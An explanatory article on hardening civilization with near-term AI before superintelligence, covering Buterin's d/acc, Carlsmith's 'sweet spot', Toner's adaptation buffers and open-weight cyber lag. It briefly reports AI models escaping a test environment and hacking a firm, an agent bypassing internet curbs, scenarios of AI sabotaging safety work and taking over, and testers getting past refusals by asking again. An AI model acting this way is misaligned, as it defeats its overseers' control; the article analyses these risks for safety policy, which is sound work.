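# Using near-term AI to harden civilization before superintelligence

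## What the proposal is and where it came from

Hardening civilization with near-term AI is a proposed strategy for reducing the dangers of much more advanced AI. Its supporters want people to use today's AI systems to repair software, catch and treat disease faster and improve public decisions, and to get much of this done before far stronger systems exist. Computer security offers a small example. Google built an AI agent called Big Sleep to help researchers find unknown software flaws, and in 2025 it reportedly foiled an attempted attack by reaching one such flaw before the attackers could use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment of AI risks that drew on more than 100 experts, cites the case and marks its source as industry-affiliated.

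The larger proposal is to bring about that order of events on purpose, and well beyond software. Hardening means changing systems in advance so that attacks on them fail, spread less or do less damage. Examples include repairing flaws in a hospital's network and filtering viruses out of the air in a city's buildings. Near-term AI means systems, available now or soon, that can do much skilled work but cannot overpower humanity. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability at nearly every kind of mental work, the sense used in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). The strategy requires an interval between the two, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has called a "sweet spot".

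### Some terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. For example, a program might set aside memory for a name of 100 letters but never check how many letters arrive. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, and an attacker may be able to choose the extra letters so that the computer runs them as commands. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the specially written name is the exploit, a working method of using it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, here by adding the check, but it protects a machine only once somebody installs it. Security workers list known vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, where each entry, called a CVE, has its own number so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to. Big Sleep looks for flaws that even the software's maker doesn't know about,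 and which are therefore not yet in any catalogue.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run. Its maker cannot recall the copies, and users can remove its built-in restrictions far more easily than those of a closed model, which stays on a company's servers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. If that lag persists, a vulnerability-finding ability that a company now reserves for trusted users will be publicly available about a year later, so defenders would have roughly that long to act on what the closed model finds.

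### From Bostrom to the laboratories

The strategy is based on a principle that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, called differential technological development. Societies can seldom stop a technology for good, but they may be able to influence which technologies arrive first, by delaying dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, a fast way to make vaccines is worth more if it arrives before cheap tools for designing viruses than if it arrives ten years after them.

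Bostrom's principle does not specify who should do the protective work. In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that AI do much of it. He considered a company close to building extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI. Moving too fast may cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly may let a less careful rival cause one. Part of his answer was "defensive deployment", in which the careful company waits until it has good reason to think a system is safe, then releases it urgently. Once many organisations use AI to find and repair flaws, a hostile AI of about the same ability has fewer left to find. It would also struggle to earn money or win allies in an economy full of safe AI competitors. Karnofsky did not expect ordinary commercial incentives to bring all this about.

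In his version, most of the defensive work would come after some developer had built AI that was both reliably safe and powerful enough to transform the economy. The current proposal starts earlier, with weaker AI. This makes it less dependent on solving the hardest safety problems first, but also limits what the AI can do.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, approached the subject through technology policy in his essay "My techno-optimism", published in late 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the essay was a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm. He thought that delaying technology in general by even a decade would do great harm, and he cited the rise in life expectancy over the past century as evidence. But he also thought that progress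 needs the right direction as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead there. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

Buterin called his programme d/acc, for defensive acceleration. The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that favours faster technological progress of every kind. The "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential, the last taken from Bostrom's idea. Buterin connected the first three by arguing that communities can stay free without a strong protector where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, while people tend to end up in continual conflict or under whoever is strongest where attack is easy.

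Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, defended the combination by asking what happens when someone gives up one part of it:

- Without the emphasis on defence, power may be widely spread, but there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of one actor posing as protector and staying on top for good.
- Without decentralization, safety depends on a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. His example is the pandemic, in which he blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.
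- Without acceleration, everyone has to hold back together, and whoever finds a deniable way to cheat gets ahead.

This last argument is the most open to dispute. Buterin himself considers nuclear non-proliferation a case where holding back has worked so far, and he claims only that such restraint cannot work forever.

### The four kinds of defence

Buterin sorted defensive technologies by what they protect. He divided those for the physical world into physical defence, which covers large things, and bio-defence, which covers very small ones. Physical defence includes missile defences, but above all infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, since he expects those breakdowns to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. For bio-defence, he wanted cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and a process for making vaccines or other preventive treatments widely available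 within a month of a pandemic's start.

He divided digital defence into cyber-defence and info-defence, according to how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber-defence protects against clear wrongdoers, such as a thief who breaks into a digital wallet, and includes secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems and cryptography. Info-defence tools help with problems such as misinformation, where reasonable people disagree about who is misleading whom. He admired Community Notes, a system on Twitter (now X) that attaches corrections to posts and chooses those that users across the political spectrum approve of, rather than the most popular ones.

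The 2023 essay treats AI mainly as a danger and gives it a modest role as a tool. In the later essay, Buterin asks how an AI could take over the world and matches each route with a type of defence: cyber-defence if it hacks computers, bio-defence if it creates a plague, and info-defence if it persuades people to trust it or to distrust one another. He also lists present-day and near-future AI among the tools that can speed up this work. Later in 2025, he replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, arguing that such defences could hold up better than *AI 2027* assumes.

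By then the idea had a following. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, interviewed Buterin about the first essay and told listeners about a programme named "def/acc at EF". In the autumn of 2024, a full day of talks at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, brought together people working on all the branches of d/acc. Buterin's list of progress for that year includes open-source vaccines and the use of cryptographic proofs in government identity systems. This activity does not show that the world has become harder for an attacker to harm.

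In 2026 the AI laboratories took up the part of the programme closest to their own products. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to a powerful model so they could look for flaws in important software. OpenAI, in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), announced plans to widen access and loosen its restrictions on security work through its Daybreak programme. Giving defenders a powerful model earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else is called differential access. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the United States government make some of the necessary tools available as open source. It adds that Congress would ideally also pay for important non-profits to diagnose and patch their software.

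The AI available for such work had grown much stronger by late 2026. In February of that year, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a looser measure, the length of task that a system completes half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, a range where METR's tests are no longer reliable. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. However, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving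 AI* (2026).

### How hardening differs from other safety work

Hardening changes the things that an AI might attack. A patched server resists a criminal, a criminal with a chatbot, or an AI acting on its own, and the person who patches it needs no influence over how the attacking system was built. Alignment research and safeguards instead change the AI or how people can use it. Alignment research tries to make an AI system use its abilities as people intend. Safeguards try to stop a system from doing harm whatever its inclinations, for example by making it refuse a request for help with a weapon or by filtering its output.

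That independence is the main reason to want hardening as well as the other two. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 argument by Bernardi and colleagues that as training costs fall, more people will deploy powerful systems without safeguards, so efforts that only modify AI systems will become less effective over time. Open-weight models are an example, since even a company's best safeguards can't protect against a copy from which someone has removed them. But the independence is limited if AI does the hardening, because the defenders must be able to trust that AI, which requires some alignment work to have already succeeded.

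Pausing development differs from the other measures because it gains time without repairing anything. Buterin took it up in response to the objection he found most compelling, which came from AI safety researchers. They argued that defensive technology would be a fine plan if we had fifty years, but artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, may be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, they said, someone must also slow down the dangerous work. Buterin answered with two measures. One would make people legally liable for harm done with AI, possibly including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it.

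If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Under one design, industrial AI hardware would contain a special chip and run only if three major international bodies sent approval every week. He regarded both measures as stopgaps, because a computation that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, and the defences have to be in place by then. On this view, a pause and a hardening programme depend on each other, though many people who want one have little enthusiasm for the other.

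### Societal resilience

Governments and researchers often discuss the same work under a broader name, societal resilience, which Bengio and colleagues define as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harmful shocks. For example, a hospital resists a cyberattack by fixing weaknesses beforehand and asking for a second proof of identity at login. It absorbs the attack by cutting off the infected part of its network while backup systems keep the wards running. It recovers by restoring its data from offline copies, without paying a ransom. Afterwards it adapts, perhaps by reporting the incident so that others can learn from it. Hardening mostly covers resisting and absorbing, along with any preparation that speeds recovery.

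Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to defend against AI-enabled harm "uneven and largely untested". They find that procedures for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is still at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence that most measures work where AI is involved, and the examples Bengio and colleagues list come from threats that did not involve AI. They also warn that a tool for finding vulnerabilities can help attackers as readily as defenders. Their assessment dates from February 2026, so it does not cover what the laboratories' later programmes achieved, but those programmes deal chiefly with software and have changed little about the other kinds of defence.

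Even measuring a country's resilience has proved difficult. Gandhi and colleagues propose using indicators such as how quickly organisations install patches, how many security professionals a country has and how large its medical stockpiles are. When they tried this on Australia, they found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. They also could not say whether Australia was adequately prepared, because they had no agreed standard or scores for other countries to compare it with. They did identify specific weaknesses, including in stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies and in the lack of screening for purchases of chemical and biological materials.

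## The argument in seven premises

People who doubt that hardening will work often doubt different parts of the case for it. One person thinks that AI will be too dangerous by the time it is useful, while another thinks that nobody will install the repairs. The conclusion they dispute is that people should use near-term AI to harden civilization now, because this will leave us safer when far stronger AI arrives. It depends on seven premises:

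1. There is a period in which AI can do much of the defensive work but cannot yet overpower us.
2. People can trust the AI's work, or check it.
3. The job is finite, or at least the part that matters is.
4. What the AI finds becomes installed defences in time.
5. Someone pays for the work and has the authority to do it.
6. The same AI does not help attackers more in the meantime.
7. The resulting defences still count against stronger systems.

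Suppose a water company's pumps run on twenty-year-old software. The company needs an AI that is good enough to find the flaws in that software but too weak to take over the company or anything else (premise 1). Its engineers must be able to tell that the repairs are genuine and contain no back door (2). The number of flaws within an attacker's reach must be small enough that removing a thousand leaves noticeably fewer (3). Someone then has to stop the pumps and install the repairs before an attack (4), which costs money and may require the consent of a manufacturer or regulator (5). A criminal with the same AI must not find flaws faster than the engineers fix them (6). Finally, the repairs must still give some protection against an AI much smarter than the one that made them (7).

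Several of these premises correspond to worries Carlsmith raised about using AI for safety work in general. An AI capable enough to help may already be capable enough to disempower humanity, in which case premise 1 is false. Premise 2 could fail because people can't judge the work, even when the AI has no harmful aims, or because a power-seeking AI deliberately does poor work on safety while doing good work elsewhere. He also feared that there would be too little time and investment, which are problems for premises 4 and 5.

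Most of the premises can be partly true. Premise 4, for example, may hold for phones, which update themselves overnight, but fail for water pumps. If each of the seven premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all seven being true would be about 21 per cent. But they are connected. A longer period in premise 1 leaves more time to install defences, and a larger budget speeds up the installation, so success on one premise can make others more likely. It can also make others less likely, because a stronger AI can do more of the defensive work but is harder to check and more useful to criminals.

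### Three threats

How much has to go right also depends on which threats the defences are meant to stop. The most familiar is human misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warned that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a similar American worry about terrorists, criminals and hostile states, and adds that companies were soon using Chinese open-weight models with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. AI gives such attackers skills they lack, but they still have human motives, so a thief who wants money will usually move on if a target becomes too expensive to rob.

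The next threat is a moderately capable AI that acts against its operators. In July 2026, according to Small Wars Journal, OpenAI indicated that its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into an AI firm on their own initiative. An AI like this can do serious damage, but people can still stop it, if necessary by cutting off the data centres, networks or electricity it runs on. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, classes these as cases where regaining control is "extremely costly". He includes accidents in which no AI intends harm, such as many systems reacting to one another too fast for their overseers to step in. For those he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges.

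The last threat is a superintelligence whose aims conflict with ours. Regaining control may be impossible, and defenders cannot list the attacks in advance because a much cleverer opponent would probably choose one they hadn't thought of.

The border between the second threat and the third depends partly on the defences. An AI that could take over a badly defended world might fail in a well-defended one. Gruetzemacher therefore wants to move cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly" by relying on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. For example, a person at a power station could shut it down with a physical switch that no software can override.

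### The weak and the strong conclusion

Premises 1 to 6 are enough for a weak conclusion, that hardening with near-term AI will reduce the harm from human attackers and from moderately capable AI. The strong conclusion, that hardening will also make a superintelligence substantially less likely to take over, needs premise 7 as well. Even if premise 7 is false and a superintelligence could get past every defence that near-term AI helps to build, the water company's repairs would still keep out a gang that wants a ransom, and they might stop an escaped AI that knows only the usual methods of attack.

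The strong conclusion also requires stronger versions of the other premises. A company can protect itself from most thieves by closing the easy ways in, even if a few difficult ones remain. A superintelligence might need only one, so premise 3 would have to hold for nearly every important system at once.

Many supporters of resilience need only the weak conclusion. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that a country's gains from AI depend on how much benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A government could accept that and spend heavily on resilience without any view on superintelligence.

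The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and political power, offers another reason for hardening. It argues that fear of an AI catastrophe gives governments a motive to lock down the technology and put a few people in charge of it, and that technical defences would remove that motive. This benefit would be smaller if the defences worked only against the first two threats, because a government afraid of superintelligence would still have a reason to centralize control of AI.

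Even if premise 7 is false and only the weak conclusion holds, hardening might help indirectly with superintelligence. Carlsmith points out that better countermeasures lengthen the period in which AI is useful but can't disempower humanity. Hardening could then help without stopping any superintelligence itself, but only if researchers used the extra time to learn how to make stronger systems safe.

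Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues for a less demanding version of premise 7, in which defences need not guarantee victory over a hostile AI. If the AI already holds a powerful position, a high chance that its attack would partly fail could deter it, because it would have much to lose. The argument is weaker if the AI expects people to shut it down anyway or can quietly remove the defences first.

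### The contrast with a pivotal act

Some researchers have looked for a "pivotal act", a single intervention by one AI that would largely end the danger, such as disabling every rival project before any of them could build something dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by Carlsmith, said he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some such task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. That he would accept such odds shows how bad he thought the alternatives were.

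A pivotal act would avoid several difficulties of hardening. No water company would have to install anything, and nobody would have to find every flaw. But the AI would need to be powerful enough to force an outcome on the whole world, so a pivotal act gives up premise 1 and depends almost entirely on premise 2. Whoever controlled the AI would also be deciding for everyone else.

Hardening spreads the risk over many smaller actions, and a bad repair at one company need not undo good ones elsewhere. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that the danger can be greatly reduced without any single pivotal act, and that searching for one leads to unrealistic ideas of what AI laboratories should do. Carlsmith agrees, and suggests the phrase "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". The disadvantage is that many improvements made by organisations that don't coordinate may not reduce the danger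 enough to make the world safe.

### Kokotajlo's challenge

Buterin's essay on deterrence was a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario whose lead author is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In its worse ending, the leading American company, OpenBrain, wrongly believes that its AI is safe. An AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objected that the leading AI acquires almost godlike powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

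He attached three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with much of this but challenged Buterin to write his own scenario. It would begin with a page on defences people could start building immediately, then a page on where events depart from *AI 2027*. The rest would run to about 2035 and explain how the hostile AIs fail to take over even though company and political leaders trust them. Kokotajlo predicted that the defences would come too late. Buterin wanted people to have AI analysts to help them resist manipulation, but perhaps nobody could build these until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone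 who tried.

This is mainly a challenge to premises 1 and 4. Someone arguing in general terms can claim that defences will improve as AI improves, but someone writing a scenario has to specify who builds each defence, with which AI, and in what year. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps pace, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. His question is as much about who does the work (premise 5) as about whether AI is capable of it.

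Kokotajlo also challenged premise 2 in his replies. He thought the hostile AIs could run impressive defensive projects and leave out only the ones that would stop them. The researcher Tom Davidson suggested a test in which the company would ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts separately for theirs, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo answered that experts could already think of governance reforms that OpenAI ought to make, yet few people take the lack of those reforms as proof of bad intentions. He accepted that things would be different if everyone at the company distrusted its AI.

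Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far behind the defenders could be without losing. Kokotajlo feared that a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would lose, while Davidson thought six months would matter little because building physical infrastructure takes years. Buterin had explained to 80,000 Hours that the value of a lead depends on whether growth speeds up. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio between two competitors' power stays the same. If the power of both doubles every year, a six-month lead always means about 1.4 times as much power. But if progress speeds up until power doubles every month, the same lead means 64 times as much, and premise 7 becomes far harder to satisfy.

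Kokotajlo challenged premise 7 more directly with the example of France. He agreed that Buterin's conditions might prevent a sudden, total victory by Consensus-1, but not that they would stop it from winning a war. Even if France's power grid could resist a superintelligent hacker, France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. This challenge bears much less on premise 3, that the number of flaws is finite. Kokotajlo also said he expects attack to beat defence where AI is concerned, which would count against premise 6, but the problem with the dates would remain even if he were wrong.

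Some scenarios come close to what he asked for. The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes one future built on d/acc, with input from Buterin and a timeline to 2035. It is meant as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction, so it gives little evidence that the defences would arrive in time. In *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, the pseudonymous writer shanzson sides with Buterin but expects some alarming event to make governments regulate superintelligence so heavily that they almost ban it, and humanity survives at least partly because of those restrictions.

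Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, proposed a similar solution in July 2026. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as able as the greatest human geniuses. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres, under controls that would not contain a superintelligence, and use them to work on alignment and most other problems. The plan thus tries to make premise 1 true by treaty, but it relies more heavily on premise 5. One critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments over what to prohibit.

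## The time window for the work

Premise 1 says that for some period AI can do much of the defensive work but cannot yet overpower us. Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety sweet spot" gives this a more exact form. It is the range of AI ability in which two conditions hold together:

1. The leading AI systems could radically improve our ability to deal with dangerous AI, if people succeed in getting that work out of them.
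2. Given the precautions people take, those systems have no way of disempowering humanity that has a non-trivial chance of success.

The time window lasts as long as the leading systems stay in this range. When it opens and closes depends on people as well as on the AI. An AI may be able to find the flaws in a water company's software, but the company gains nothing if nobody gives the AI the code or can tell its good reports from its bad ones. Stronger precautions can delay the window's close by keeping the same AI safe for longer.

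Different jobs may have different windows. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help governments coordinate before it can do alignment research. Similarly, AI that is good at repairing software could arrive well before AI that shortens vaccine testing.

He is not confident that we will get a useful window. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or it might move from useful to dangerous too quickly. Suppose, on an invented scale, that AI becomes useful for hardening at level 5 and able to overpower us at level 8. If it improves by one level a year, we have three years. If AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up to one level a month, we have three months for the same work. One of his main practical worries is that AI will learn to speed up AI research well before it becomes good at safety work, which would make the window open later and close sooner.

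A commenter on the essay objected that there is no single line between safe and unsafe AI, because each developer has its own, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications to keep the model simple. But the objection matters for hardening, because if one careless company lets a leading system out of the safe range, the window closes for everyone, including a water company using a different firm's AI.

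### Where to spend a limited amount of restraint

Suppose companies and governments agree to hold AI back for two years in total. If they use up the two years early, people will do most of the safety work themselves during that time, with weak AI to help. If they wait until AI can overpower humanity, they will spend the two years relying on it to choose not to. Carlsmith therefore thinks the sweet spot is an especially good time for restraint, because each extra month provides another month of work by AI that is very useful but unable to take over.

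He also gives reasons to doubt this. Slowing down early may not reduce the restraint available later, and it could make a later slowdown easier, because governments would have practised negotiating and built ways to check on each other. People have good reason to distrust a company that races ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment. The sweet spot is also more dangerous than the period before it, because AI at that stage may be held back only by our precautions and could drive rapid further progress if someone set it to that task.

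### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes a different window, which she calls an adaptation buffer, between a capability's first appearance in the leading models and the point where almost anyone can use it. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare.

The buffer exists because training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while reproducing any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She concludes that governments cannot keep a fixed capability scarce for ever. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone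 with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Carlsmith's window closes when the strongest AI becomes too strong, whoever controls it, whereas each capability has its own adaptation buffer, which closes when that capability becomes cheap. The buffer for AI that helps a novice break into a power grid could run out years before the strongest AI can overpower anyone. Toner is also much less hopeful that adaptation would help against machines more capable than humans, so her argument supports the weak conclusion about human attackers but adds no support for the strong one.

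Much of the work she has in mind doesn't need AI. Governments could stockpile protective equipment, or teach the operators of power stations and waterworks what attacks to expect. This work can also start before the capability exists, if someone clearly forecasts that capability. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had found in its own tests that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

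A buffer can also end without warning. Toner mentions that someone might find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### The timing condition

For software, the idea of a buffer leads to a simple inequality. Defenders are in time if

*time to find + time to fix + time to install < lead over attackers*

where the lead runs from the day defenders can use a capability to the day attackers can use it. The figures below are invented, in months, to show how it works.

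| System | Find | Fix | Install | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Hospital network | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Water company's pumps | 1 | 3 | 12 | 16 |

With a lead of six months, the phones are safe in time, the hospital is a month late and the water company is ten months late. If AI made finding and fixing flaws ten times faster, the hospital's total would fall to 4.3 months, so it would finish in time. The water company's total would fall only to 12.4 months, because stopping the pumps and installing the repairs takes most of its time. Even if AI found and fixed every flaw instantly, the water company would still be six months late.

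Lengthening the lead has a similar effect. Three more months would be enough for the hospital, even without the faster AI, but far too little for the water company. Although the water company would still finish late with the faster AI, its period of exposure would fall from ten months to a little over six, which helps if attackers take some time to target it.

The inequality also has to hold for each new capability. If the leading models learn to find a new kind of flaw every three months, and the hospital needs four months to install each batch of repairs, the next batch will arrive before the hospital has finished installing the last.

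### How large the lead is

One way to estimate the lead is to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, since an attacker can run an open-weight model without a company monitoring its use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this lag in general ability with an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six on a stricter test that required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score. Epoch AI's earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

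These figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Part of that difference may arise because outside firms run the open-weight models badly during private tests. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch AI's index can't include those.

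General ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability, which the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The gap was wider in a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It is also unclear whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a well-defended real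 one would be harder to attack.

For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking. The lead in hacking therefore seems to have shrunk, while Epoch AI's figures suggest that the lead in general ability has grown slightly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other groups' data to put the lead in general ability at four to eight months. Six months is a reasonable round number for the lead, but plans should allow for it to change.

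The lead is harder to estimate for the newest abilities, because researchers can measure a lag only once an open-weight model has caught up. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps as quickly. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that they hadn't yet. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but remained far behind the leading American models.

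Low prices also help attackers, since someone who can afford many attempts needs less skill at each. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to help with the short tasks, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again.

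All these figures apply to attackers who have to wait for an open-weight model. A government with its own AI laboratory doesn't have to wait, so the water company could have no lead over a hostile state. A criminal who steals a closed model or gets around its restrictions doesn't have to wait either.

### Giving defenders a longer lead

Differential access can lengthen defenders' lead by starting it earlier. Suppose a developer gives selected defenders a new closed model three months before release, and open-weight models match it six months after release. The defenders then have nine months, enough for the hospital in the table. This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Early access works best for software that many organisations share, because a few trusted teams can search an operating system on behalf of everyone who runs it. It helps less with a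 control program that only one water company uses, unless that company also has access. Giving more organisations access helps more defenders but also gives thieves more places to steal it from.

Developers can also lengthen the defenders' lead by waiting before they publish the parameters of a powerful model. Toner supports such delays as long as nobody expects them to last. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered system in which a developer may release a model more openly only after showing that the risks are manageable. The weak point, as the paper notes, is that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. The defenders' lead therefore depends on how long the least patient capable developer waits.

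### Pauses as bought time

A pause at the leading companies gives defenders more time by keeping the strongest AI in the sweet spot for longer. It doesn't lengthen the buffer for a capability that already exists, because the developers of open-weight models can keep working and catch up sooner. To give the water company sixteen months instead of six, those developers have to slow down as well.

The pauses of 2026 were short, and the companies made them to deal with their own safety problems. OpenAI, in *Path to Astra*, described a two-week halt to some of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reported that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped other training of its most capable models and most of those models' use of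 software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Restricting tool use may have been a sensible precaution, but it limits how much software the models can repair, and Carlsmith's case for pausing in the sweet spot assumes that people keep using the AI.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for something longer, "an extra year or two", in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step. Evaluators may make development safer, but they don't slow it by themselves. The extra year or two depends on the other two steps, and only global cooperation would reach the Chinese developers of open-weight models.

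Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks such cooperation may be less hopeless than people assume. In one of his examples, a country puts the chance of human extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. The country has reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, so a country that cares enough about surviving would hold back too. This reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush whatever the other does.

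Waiting also has drawbacks. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Carlsmith also assumes, for illustration, a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of some other catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins civilization. On these figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve that. He reports that Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, favoured a shorter delay in 2026, of perhaps a few years at most.

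Hardening changes this calculation because each further year of waiting becomes less dangerous if people use the delay to detect outbreaks sooner and make vaccines faster. But if AI spreads the skills for making biological weapons faster than the defences improve, each year becomes more dangerous, and a long pause could do more harm than a short one.

### Changing which capability comes first

Defenders can also try to make their own tools arrive earlier. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that a small acceleration can matter a great deal when AI is improving quickly, because it can reverse the order in which a dangerous capability and the protection against it appear. Suppose AI that can help a novice order the ingredients of a dangerous virus arrives in June, and AI that can reliably screen such orders arrives in September. Bringing the screening forward by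 four months would make it available in May, before the dangerous capability arrives.

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests several ways to bring a useful application forward:

- Collect the data it needs. To build AI that helps people avoid serious mistakes, researchers could gather records of mistakes that people have made.
- Create good ways of evaluating it. Developers can train a system much faster when they can score its work automatically, and a respected test gives them something to aim at.
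- Give it more computing power. As AI does more of the research, whoever allocates the computers will increasingly decide which fields advance.
- Prepare people to adopt it, with an easier interface, a name they trust, or privacy protections without which they wouldn't use it.

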